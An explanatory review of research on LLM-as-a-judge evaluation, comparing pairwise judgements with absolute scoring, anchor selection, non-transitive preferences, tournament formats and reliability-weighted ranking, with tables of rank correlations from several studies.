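Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, viewed comparing much more favourably. They used five benchmarks with answer keys: school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They removed any answer options so that models had to write their own answers. A judge without the key then chose which of two answers it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt ranked the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these choices, and compared this ranking with the models' true accuracy.

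The judge also marked each answer on its own as correct, incorrect or not attempted, again without the answer key. This scoring is coarser than a grade from 1 to 10.

When the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the ranking from comparisons had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. SimpleQA was harder, since gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of its questions correctly. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 models on SimpleQA, comparing answers misordered 11 (20%) and marking them directly misordered 21 (38.2%).

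The results for other judges are less tidy. The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and true accuracy:

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | SimpleQA, comparing | SimpleQA, marking | Mean of five benchmarks, comparing | Mean of five benchmarks, marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
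| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

(The 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b implies 12 misordered pairs, one more than the paper reports elsewhere.)

With a strong judge such as o3, scoring was about as reliable as comparing, or slightly more so. With three of the four weak judges, comparing was more reliable on SimpleQA. With gpt-oss-20b, scoring had a lower average than comparing entirely because of SimpleQA, and was slightly more reliable on the other four benchmarks. Only Phi-4 was less reliable when scoring on all five.

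The SimpleQA test was also easier for the comparing judge than for the marking judge. Models may decline to answer its questions, and the Claude models did so 36% to 62% of the time. Remeli and Hardt dropped pairs containing such a reply from the comparisons, but the marking judge had to recognise these replies. Phi-4 wrongly marked 1,547 of 2,018 of them as incorrect, which pushed down the models that declined most often. Phi-4's score of −0.48 therefore partly reflects a mistake that the comparing judge could not make.

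A judge can put models in the right order even when it misjudges how good their answers are. Gemma, the exception among the weak judges, accepted 91.3% of all attempted answers, although most models got most of these questions wrong. It still ranked the models well because it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models, but only 1.2% to 2.2% of those from the three most accurate.

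### What decides when both answers are right

In almost 58% of these comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. Rankings based only on these pairs still had a tau of 0.68 with true accuracy, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own family changed the rankings only slightly, so the more accurate models' answers evidently had some other advantage.

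Remeli and Hardt traced part of it to what they call echo, in which a model keeps writing after giving its final answer. It may repeat "The answer is 42" many times or invent and answer new questions in the same format. They found echo in 65% of answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

An experiment tested whether echo itself affected the verdicts by adding it to one answer in 500 pairs that had none, repeating the question and answer three times. The judge, o3, originally chose answer A in 65% of the pairs. This fell to 29% when A had the echo and rose to 81% when B had it. In a further test on 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the difference between the two conditions was 7 percentage points, compared with 52 in the first test, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the sample was small,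 and an effect of up to 21 points would still fit the data.

So o3 relied on echo mostly when correctness didn't decide between the answers. Because weaker models echo more, this improved the ranking. It also explains why these results don't contradict those of Tripathi and colleagues, who deliberately added an attractive style to the worse answer. In both cases, a judge that compares answers picks up small differences, which are useful evidence when they come from the models' real weaknesses but misleading when someone has added them on purpose.

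Developers have a motive to train models to stop cleanly and sound sure of themselves, which anyone can do without making a model more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models tuned to win comparisons. They also limit their conclusions to questions with known answers. A judge can often ignore style once it sees whether an answer about a date is right or wrong, but there may be no right or wrong answer when it judges a letter of condolence.

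### Weak and strong judges on open-ended prompts

Gao and colleagues tested both forms on more open-ended material. Their judges assessed 18 models on the prompts of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and the researchers compared each ranking with Arena's. For scoring they averaged the grades, and for comparing they had the judge pick a winner from every pair in both orders. These are the values of tau for four of the judges:

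| Judge | AlpacaEval, scoring | AlpacaEval, comparing | Arena-Hard, scoring | Arena-Hard, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

For the two GPT-4 judges, whether comparing or scoring was more reliable depended on the prompts, and the differences were fairly small. The choice mattered a great deal for Llama-3.1-70B, whose average scores on Arena-Hard's prompts misordered about 40 of the 153 pairs of models, while its comparisons misordered 14. Comparing takes many more judgements, but some of the open judges were still more reliable when comparing even when both methods used the same number.

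The weaker judges' grades were bunched so closely that their averages were little use for ranking the models, but the grades still contained some information. Gao and colleagues converted the grades on each prompt into wins, so that a model with an 8 beat a model with a 7, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. On AlpacaEval, this raised Llama's tau from 0.40 to 0.73, nearly as high as when Llama compared responses directly.

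The two calculations can disagree because an average gives large differences more weight. Suppose A gets one grade more than B on eight prompts out of ten, but six grades less on each of the other two. A wins more prompts, but its total is four grades lower. Counting wins reduces the effect of the two low grades, which helps if they are the judge's mistakes, but the average is the better guide if A's two answers really were terrible. Counting wins doesn't always help, though. For Mixtral on Arena-Hard, the conversion lowered tau from 0.52 to 0.20.

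Rankings usually got worse when judges comparing two answers had to say how much better the winner was. When the judges chose from five verdicts, as in Arena-Hard, instead of just naming a winner, GPT-4o's tau on AlpacaEval fell from 0.75 to 0.50 and Llama's from 0.76 to 0.36. The researchers suspect that open models struggle with the more complex instructions. Judges may also have the same trouble separating "better" from "much better" as they do separating a 7 from an 8.

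Neither comparing nor scoring reliably ranked closely matched models. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval, tau dropped by about 0.25 for models within roughly 40 Arena points of each other. Using Arena's ranking as the reference may also favour comparing, because that ranking comes from people who compare answers side by side. If a confident tone misleads both people and model judges when they compare answers, a comparing judge will agree with Arena partly because it makes the same mistakes.

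A judge can also analyse each answer separately before comparing them. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judging procedures with 25 open models on pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. The procedure with the highest average accuracy had the judge analyse each answer alone and then choose between them. It agreed with people 67.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% when the judge simply picked the better answer.

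Nearly all of that gain came from a set of pairs designed to mislead judges with answers that look good but don't follow the instructions. Separate analysis raised accuracy on those pairs from 53.5% to 61.8%, but lowered it by a point on MT-Bench. This fits the idea that judges are less easily distracted when they consider one answer at a time. Weaker judges benefited most. In a ranking of the 15 procedures by their best result with any judge, separate analysis came only seventh. All 15 ended in a comparison, so the study can't show whether separate grades alone would have worked as well.

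The wording of the instructions mattered about as much. The same 25 judges averaged 59.4% accuracy with AlpacaEval's instructions, 64.8% with Arena-Hard's, and 66.2% with a simple request to pick the better answer. Any test of comparing against scoring has to use different instructions for each, so some of the reported differences may come from one prompt being better written than the other.

The rule that weak judges gain most from comparing also has an apparent exception. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, had model judges assess attempts at simulated control tasks to train the programs that made them. Comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than single scores, and the gap was wider for the stronger judge. When both attempts had failed by a similar margin, the judge was close to guessing. Control tasks differ greatly from chat, but the result shows that a stronger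 judge won't always close the gap between comparing and scoring.

### Telling models apart when all of them are right

Comparing had its clearest success on a different task, estimating how capable a model is from questions it has already answered correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) deals with benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. The researchers picked questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved, and showed judges only correct solutions, usually with the models' reasoning and tool use. They then tested how well the judges' verdicts predicted the performance of newer models on harder questions.

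In one form, the judge decided which of two solutions came from the more capable model. In the other, it rated the capability behind a single solution from 1 to 10. The researchers used older models of known capability to convert both kinds of verdict into predictions. The table shows the mean squared error for 16 newer models, along with the error from simply assuming that every new model matches the average older one:

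| Field | Assuming the average | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

After taking square roots, the typical error was about 0.5 units of capability for comparing, 1.0 for scoring and 1.2 for the simple assumption. But comparing beat the simple assumption by a statistically significant margin only in coding and cybersecurity. For the models of early 2026, scoring was slightly ahead of comparing in science (0.20 against 0.25) and well ahead in mathematics (0.20 against 0.57). In mathematics, comparing also did worse than the simple assumption, and showing the judge more questions increased its error. More questions would have reduced random error, so the judge probably had a consistent bias.

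One physics question illustrates the difference between scoring and comparing. Two models of very different ability, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-5.2, both gave the correct energy levels for a simple quantum system. When the judge scored the solutions separately, it gave each a 6, described on the scale as the level of the top 1% of people. When it compared them, it chose GLM-5.2 in both orders because that model had derived the result step by step, while the other had mostly recalled it. GLM-5.2 is the more capable model, but its derivation contained an error about the sum of two squares, which the judge missed in all four verdicts.

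That may be enough to estimate capability, but it is less reassuring for judging answers. A person who only needed the energy levels got nothing more from the longer solution, and a student might have copied the error.

Cues like this can also stop working. The study's first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, arrived in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 compared these models' mathematics solutions with those of older models and underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models but 0.24 for the other new models of the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was only part of the problem. Across all the new models of that half-year, scoring had a lower error than comparing in mathematics (3.03 against 3.97) but a much higher one in science (4.14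 against 0.65).

### The right order and the right place on the scale

A ranking needs only the right order, while deciding whether something is good enough also depends on where its score falls on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) examines the two separately. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10 and, separately, chose the better paper in each of 1,160 pairs. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from these choices.

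The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the human reviewers' scores were 0.422 for rating and 0.410 for comparing, a difference well within chance. But when the researchers treated any score below 6 as a rejection, comparing rejected 66.4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while rating rejected only 4.3%. Rating rejected so few because GPT-4o-mini's ratings were too high, with 97% of them between 6 and 8.

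The scores from comparing fell in a sensible range largely because of how they were converted. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so Huang and Zhou rescaled them so that the lowest-rated paper had a 1 and the highest a 10. That suited this sample, which they chose to cover the full range of quality. If all 232 papers had been excellent, the same conversion would still have given one of them a 1.

A repeat of the test on all 11,513 scored submissions removed the effect of where each method's scores fell relative to its threshold. Each threshold was moved until the method rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the reviewers' scores. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Adjusting the threshold raised the kappa for rating from 0.004 to 0.112, ahead of comparing at 0.079, and rating used about a quarter as many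 calls to the model. On this evidence, comparing had the advantage because of where its scores fell relative to the threshold, not because of how it ordered the papers.

All of these figures are poor. Rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than either method, and a single human reviewer checked against the others had a kappa of 0.341. Comparing can also give very unreliable results if the pairs are poorly chosen. A Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the reviewers' scores.

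This result weakens the argument that absolute scoring can show when every option is bad. A score can show this only if somebody has checked how good an answer has to be to get that score from the judge. A company that rejects any chat model scoring below 6 would have rejected almost none with a judge like GPT-4o-mini. It would first need human experts to grade some answers, then set the threshold based on their grades.

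### Human judges

Researchers who rely on human raters have also had to choose between comparing and scoring. For years, the main annual competition in machine translation had people rank several translations of the same sentence. In 2016 the organisers tried direct grades on a 100-point scale alongside the rankings, and in 2017 they switched to grades. Grades show how good a translation is as well as which one is better, and the organisers could rescale each person's grades to correct for harsh or lenient raters. Raters could also check each translation against a human one, which isn't possible in chat benchmarks without reference answers.

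Studies of how people judge chatbots have not found either comparing or scoring to be clearly more reliable. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith et al., 2022) tested five ways of collecting crowdworkers' judgements, including ratings and comparisons, and found that the best method depended on which models were being evaluated.

### When to use each form

The case for comparing is strongest when the aim is to rank models, the judge is weak or gives many answers similar grades, and developers haven't tuned their models to do well with that judge. Then small differences between answers are likely to reflect real differences between models, and treating them as ties would lose useful information.

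Scoring is better when the prompt sets requirements that a judge can check one by one, or when developers have a reason to make weak answers look better than they are. Only scoring can show whether a model is good enough to use, provided someone has calibrated the grades against human judgements. With a strong judge, the two methods often rank models about equally well, so it may be reasonable to choose the cheaper one. A weaker judge may compare answers better if it first examines each one alone.

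These conditions come mostly from tests on facts, formatting rules, mathematics and code. Remeli and Hardt call it an open question whether rankings from comparisons reflect correctness in open-ended settings. Gao and colleagues come closest to answering it, but their standard of quality is a set of side-by-side votes, which are also comparisons.

A better experiment would use requests for letters, plans and advice, and create differences in quality that don't depend on anyone's vote. Researchers could take a good dinner plan for someone with a nut allergy and add peanuts to a copy, or remove from a letter the one detail the user had asked for. They could then add a confident tone to the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others, with a neutral rewrite as a control. The same judges would assess every pair both by comparing the answers and by scoring them, with the same number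 of judgements for each method, and the researchers would report ties separately from wrong choices. This test would cover only flaws that researchers know how to insert. For letters that differ mainly in warmth or originality, researchers would still need people to judge which is better, and would have to choose whether to ask for comparisons or grades.

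## Whether one fixed opponent can order all models

In the earlier three-model example, A beat B 60% of the time and B beat C 70% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicted that A would beat C 78% of the time. Suppose A actually beats C only 55% of the time. A still beats both other models and B beats C, so the preferences contain no loop and the natural order is A, B, C. But a benchmark with C as its anchor ranks B first, because B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C only 55% of the time.

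The table shows the win rates under each possible anchor, with the anchor's own rate set at 50%:

| Anchor | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 45% | A, C, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% | A, B, C |
| C | 55% | 70% | 50% | B, A, C |
| None (average over all pairs) | 57.5% | 55% | 37.5% | A, B, C |

This can happen even if the judge never contradicts itself. Suppose it ranks the three answers to each of 100 prompts as follows:

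- A, B, C on 30 prompts;
- C, A, B on 30 prompts;
- B, A, C on 25 prompts;
- B, C, A on 15 prompts.

These rankings produce the percentages above. A's answer is better than B's on 60 prompts, but on each of those C either loses to both or beats both, so a benchmark that compares each model only with C records the same result for A and B. A and B get different results against C only on the last 15 prompts, where B beats C and A loses to it.

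### Contradictions on single prompts

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often real judges contradict themselves on AlpacaEval's prompts. They had the judge compare each pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and averaged the probabilities it gave. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie. They then took models three at a time and calculated the share of prompts on which the three results were inconsistent. Inconsistent results include loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C.

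| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One well ahead of two similar models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar models well ahead of one | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Each row covers just one set of three models. Across all sets of three from the study's 20 models, GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions were again most common among closely matched models.

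Most of the contradictions involve ties. Without the tie band, GPT-4 Turbo's contradiction rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to between 0.25% and 2.0%. Position bias also contributes to many contradictions. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the three similar models, it contradicted itself on 68 prompts, and on 67 of these at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the answers. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its preferences less dependent on order, but raised the number of contradictions to 153.

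This first measure counts a narrow miss the same as a complete reversal. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each preference from the other two. It measures how far the prediction is from the judge's preference. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was about twice as inconsistent as GPT-4 Turbo.

Other ways of counting give very different rates. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used AlpacaEval's prompts in *ELSPR*, but found that 68% of answers belonged to a non-transitive group when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. They treated a verdict that changed with the order of the two answers as a tie, then looked for groups of answers connected in a circle by wins and ties. Suppose a judge ties each of seven answers with its nearest neighbours in quality but correctly prefers the best answer to the worst. All seven then count as non-transitive. The 68%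 may therefore largely reflect how often the judge couldn't separate similar answers.

### Twenty rankings of the same models

Averaging over all the prompts removes nearly all of these contradictions. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found a loop among the 20 models' overall win rates only when they used a single judgement per prompt in random order. Smaller departures from the formula remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

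These departures were enough to change the rankings. The researchers ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the anchor. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two of the rankings. Both figures count a move of one place the same as a move of ten, so they can make small differences between rankings look large.

Comparing the rankings with Arena's better shows how much the anchor matters. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge all 190 pairs of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for length, this raised Kendall's tau with Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, reducing the number of misordered pairs from 17 to 13. Without the correction, tau rose from 0.632 to 0.684, and the number of misordered pairs fell from 35 to 30. Judging all pairs therefore reduced the number of misordered pairs by four or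 five and took ten times as many comparisons. Correcting AlpacaEval for length reduced it by 18 and required no new judgements.

### Why middling models make better anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested the choice of anchor on a larger scale. They had five open-weight judges compare all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they checked how closely the ranking from each possible anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

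The best anchors were mostly models from the middle of the ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, anchoring on Gemma 3 27B gave a tau of 0.957 with the full ranking, so 5 of the 231 model pairs were in the wrong order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, did almost as badly (0.827).

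The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 older models. Using Mixtral 8x22B as the anchor put one of the 55 model pairs in the wrong order, compared with six for a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and 11 for Falcon 40B, a much weaker model. AlpacaEval's official anchor is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo.

Extreme models make poor anchors for the same reason that C did in the example. If the anchor beats every other model on a prompt, or loses to every one, the results don't show which of the others did better. If k of the 21 other models beat the anchor on a prompt and the rest lose, the prompt separates k × (21 − k) of the 210 pairs. It separates no pairs when k is 0, 38 when k is 2, and 110 when k is 10. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so two thirds of the comparisons did little to rank the others.

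Those comparisons still provided some information, because the judge also recorded whether each model lost slightly or clearly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ at all, even if only in strength. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3-mini, the highest figure for any anchor. Arena-Hard officially uses o3-mini as the anchor for its hard prompts, which was a good choice for models of that period. The researchers note that the best anchor for a group of only stronger models would also have to be stronger.

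They conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. When each judge compared all pairs, tau with Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 across the five judges, a spread of 0.18. For a single judge, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, since the best and worst of 22 anchors will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

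No choice of anchor made the rankings agree closely with Arena's human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, comparing all pairs gave a tau of only 0.50. Using Qwen3 32B as the anchor gave 0.58, better than the full comparison, while o3 gave 0.32. An anchor that beats the full comparison probably does so through luck or because errors cancel out. Qwen3 235B, for instance, was among the worst anchors for reproducing the full ranking but the second best for matching Arena. A good anchor can bring a benchmark's ranking close to the one its judge would produce from all pairs, but it can't correct the judge's own preferences.

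Developers can check an anchor on a small sample before a full run. With ten prompts and at least three models, estimates of how informative each anchor would be correlated above 0.86 with the figures from the full test. Many tests don't need a separate anchor. The researchers advise someone who has improved a training method to compare the new model directly with the old one. With three models, comparing all three pairs takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an outside anchor.

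### How many prompts a comparison needs

A prompt that gives two models the same result against the anchor adds nothing to the evidence about which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore calculated how many informative prompts it takes to detect a small difference. They used a sign test, which ignores the size of each win and counts only how many informative prompts favour each model. The standard formula for the required number is

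n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Here p is the share of informative prompts on which the better model does better. The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equal, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55, the formula gives 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the share of prompts that are informative gives the total:

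| Share won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | All prompts, best anchor (61% informative) | All prompts, o3 as anchor (45% informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, so it can detect a 60% advantage with any of these anchors but can't reliably detect a 55% advantage even with the best one. A test that also uses the strength of each verdict needs fewer prompts. For a typical anchor, with 54% of prompts informative, it needs about 930 instead of 1,143, which is still more than the benchmark has.

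These figures apply to deciding between two particular models. A ranking of 22 models can be mostly right with fewer prompts, because many are far apart in quality. The average anchor's agreement with Arena rose with the number of prompts, and at about 600 it nearly matched that of the full comparison. With o3 as anchor, agreement stayed well below that level even with all 750 prompts.

### The argument that inconsistency does little harm

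Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistent judges. Most inconsistency occurs between items of nearly equal quality, where a wrong verdict has little effect on the ranking. In the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference in strength between the two items. If one item should win 91% of the time, the difference is about 2.3, and a verdict for the weaker item is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake. If it should win 51% of the time, the difference is 0.04, and either verdict is almost equally likely.

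In one simulation, every judge agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs, but some made more of their mistakes on close pairs and others on pairs that were far apart. The judges that made more mistakes on the far-apart pairs produced much worse rankings.

Six small judge models then compared two sets of school texts: 200 excerpts that teachers had compared for how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays with human grades. On the excerpts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma was consistent on only 9% of the closest quarter of pairs but on 46% of the furthest quarter, which was apparently enough to recover much of the order. No judge produced a full loop on either set of texts.

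Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs, 0.25 with consistency on close pairs, and −0.61 with non-transitivity. The last two correlations were not statistically significant, but a test on only 12 points could easily miss a moderate effect.

Evidence from chat models is less reassuring. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller judge, Prometheus, compare all pairs of 20 models on MT-Bench's questions and on four paraphrases of each. Prompts that produced more loops, including loops with some ties, gave rankings further from Arena's. Keeping only the half of the prompts with the fewest loops raised the average rank correlation with Arena from 0.86 to 0.89 for GPT-5 and from 0.83 to 0.86 for Prometheus.

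For each judge, this filter helped in five of MT-Bench's eight categories. With GPT-5 it improved the ranking on writing and made it worse on humanities questions. The overall result shows that loops can identify less useful prompts, but it doesn't show that the loops caused the errors. If all the models answer a prompt similarly, it will produce many loops and give little evidence of which model is better. If this explains the result, it is compatible with Brocai and Becker's argument.

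Their argument is weakest at the top of a leaderboard, where people pay most attention to the rankings. The school texts varied widely in quality, so pairs that were far apart could establish most of the order. Arena's top ten in November 2026 had no such pairs, since only 26 points separated first place from tenth. By the formula above, detecting a 26-point gap in direct comparisons would take about 1,100 prompts without ties, and detecting the eight-point gap between second and third place would take nearly 12,000. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more on such leaderboards.

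A judge's random errors average out over many prompts. But a judge that decides close comparisons by style may rank the weaker model higher, and adding more prompts will then make the wrong order look more certain.

A well-chosen anchor can separate strong models from weak ones, and the order it gives is usually close to the order from comparing every pair. For neighbouring models at the top of a leaderboard, the order may depend on which model is the anchor, so comparing them directly is safer.

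### Playing more opponents

The most thorough remedy is to compare every model with every other one and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results, but this takes many more comparisons than using one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues got slightly better agreement with Arena when they fit the scores to the judge's probabilities instead of rounding each one to a win or a loss.

To reduce it, they propose a method based on the Swiss system in chess, where players meet opponents with similar records. A new model joins a leaderboard of m models in these steps:

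1. The judge compares the new model with a randomly chosen model from the leaderboard on all the prompts.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the new model a provisional score.
3. The judge compares it with whichever remaining model has the closest score.
4. The fit updates the scores, and the last two steps repeat until the new model has met about log₂(m) opponents.

On a leaderboard of 100 models, a new model meets only seven opponents. Most of them are close to its level, where the results are most informative. In tests with up to 20 models, this method agreed with Arena nearly as well as comparing all pairs did, and both did better than a fixed anchor. The researchers did not test the method with a length correction. A Swiss tournament did very badly in Huang and Zhou's study of conference papers, probably because each match there was a single comparison. Here, each match covers a whole benchmark.

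*VARCO Arena* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) uses knockout tournaments instead of a fixed opponent. For each prompt, a program shuffles the models into a new bracket. The judge compares the two answers in each match, and the winners advance until one model is left. After the last prompt, a statistical fit combines all the match results into ratings on the Elo scale.

A knockout between m models takes m − 1 matches, because each match eliminates one model. With 20 models and 500 prompts, that makes 9,500 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 10,000 needed to compare every model with an outside anchor. Strong models play more matches than weak ones, so a knockout provides more evidence about the top of the ranking than the bottom.

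With good judges, the tournament improved only slightly on the anchor. On the original Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4o as judge, the tournament's rank correlation with Arena was 0.970, compared with 0.964 for the anchor. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, it was 0.811, compared with 0.756. With the two weakest judges, the tournament did worse than the anchor. Son and colleagues also report a clear advantage for the tournament in a simulation, but the simulated match results followed the Elo formula exactly, so non-transitive preferences could not arise.

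In a knockout format, a weak model reaches the second round only on prompts where its answer was unusually good, so its later matches are not a fair sample of its work. Because the fit treats all matches alike, it may underestimate the gaps between models.

A new model also can't simply join a tournament that has already finished. Son and colleagues tried placing new models with a method similar to binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible ranks. With GPT-4o as judge, this method missed a model's proper rank by 1.72 places on average, while comparing each new model with the top-ranked one missed by 1.39. However, the 1.39 is inconsistent with their separate figures for high-, middle- and low-ranked models, which are all above 1.5, so the two methods may have been about equally accurate.

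### Giving better judges more weight

Adding opponents doesn't help much if the judge is poor, and a panel that combines good and bad judges will suffer if every vote counts the same. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a term for each judge's reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

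The strengths of the two models are sᵢ and sⱼ, and γₖ measures how strongly judge k responds to the difference between them. The fit estimates every strength and γ jointly from the comparisons, without reference answers. A judge whose verdicts agree with the estimated ranking gets a high γ, and one whose verdicts look random gets a γ near zero. Since doubling every γ and halving every strength would leave the predictions unchanged, the method fixes the average of log γ at zero.

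In one panel of eight judges, γ was 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo and 0.05 for a version of Llama-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. If two models differ by 0.5 in strength, the formula predicts that Kimi will prefer the stronger one 85% of the time and the Llama version 51% of the time. The Llama version's votes therefore have almost no influence on the ranking.

Ignoring differences in judges' reliability can make a wrong ranking look more certain as data accumulate. In simulations with such differences, the ordinary fit gave biased scores. More comparisons narrowed its confidence intervals without removing the bias, so the intervals contained the true scores less and less often. The weighted fit's 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time.

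On early Arena conversations rejudged by ten models, weighting raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, though its lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, far less than the margin of error. In the panel of eight, the correlation with the reference ranking rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but this is weaker evidence because that ranking came from the same weighted method applied to more data.

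A high γ shows that a judge agrees with the panel's overall order, which isn't always right. Like a simple average, the method can't remove a bias that most judges share, and it may give less weight to a judge without that bias. The researchers leave shared biases to future work. The method still gives each model a single score, so it can't reproduce the results for A, B and C at the start of this section.

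### Repeated prompts and the single scale

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, object to single scores for a different reason. An Elo rating reflects a model's average performance over the benchmark's prompts. If one model is better at writing code and another at writing letters, their order depends on the number of prompts of each kind, so anyone who can add prompts can change their order.

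In a simulation by this Google DeepMind team, each model had a level of ability in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. At every step, a new model joined with whatever improvements earned it the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in the skill that happened to be most common in the initial prompts. They specialised even more when the simulation also added prompts that best separated the existing models, which is how benchmarks such as Arena-Hard choose their prompts.

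Liu and colleagues instead treat evaluation as a game with three players. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. The judge compares the two models' answers. The king scores between −1 and 1 depending on how clearly its model wins or loses, and the rebel gets the opposite score. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, it gets −1, which gives it a reason to find a different model that can compete with the king's. The prompt player scores more the further apart the two answers are, whichever wins.

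The players may choose at random, with any probabilities. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own probabilities. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by switching from its equilibrium strategy to that model. The highest possible rating is therefore zero, and a model that would do badly against the rebel's choices has a negative rating.

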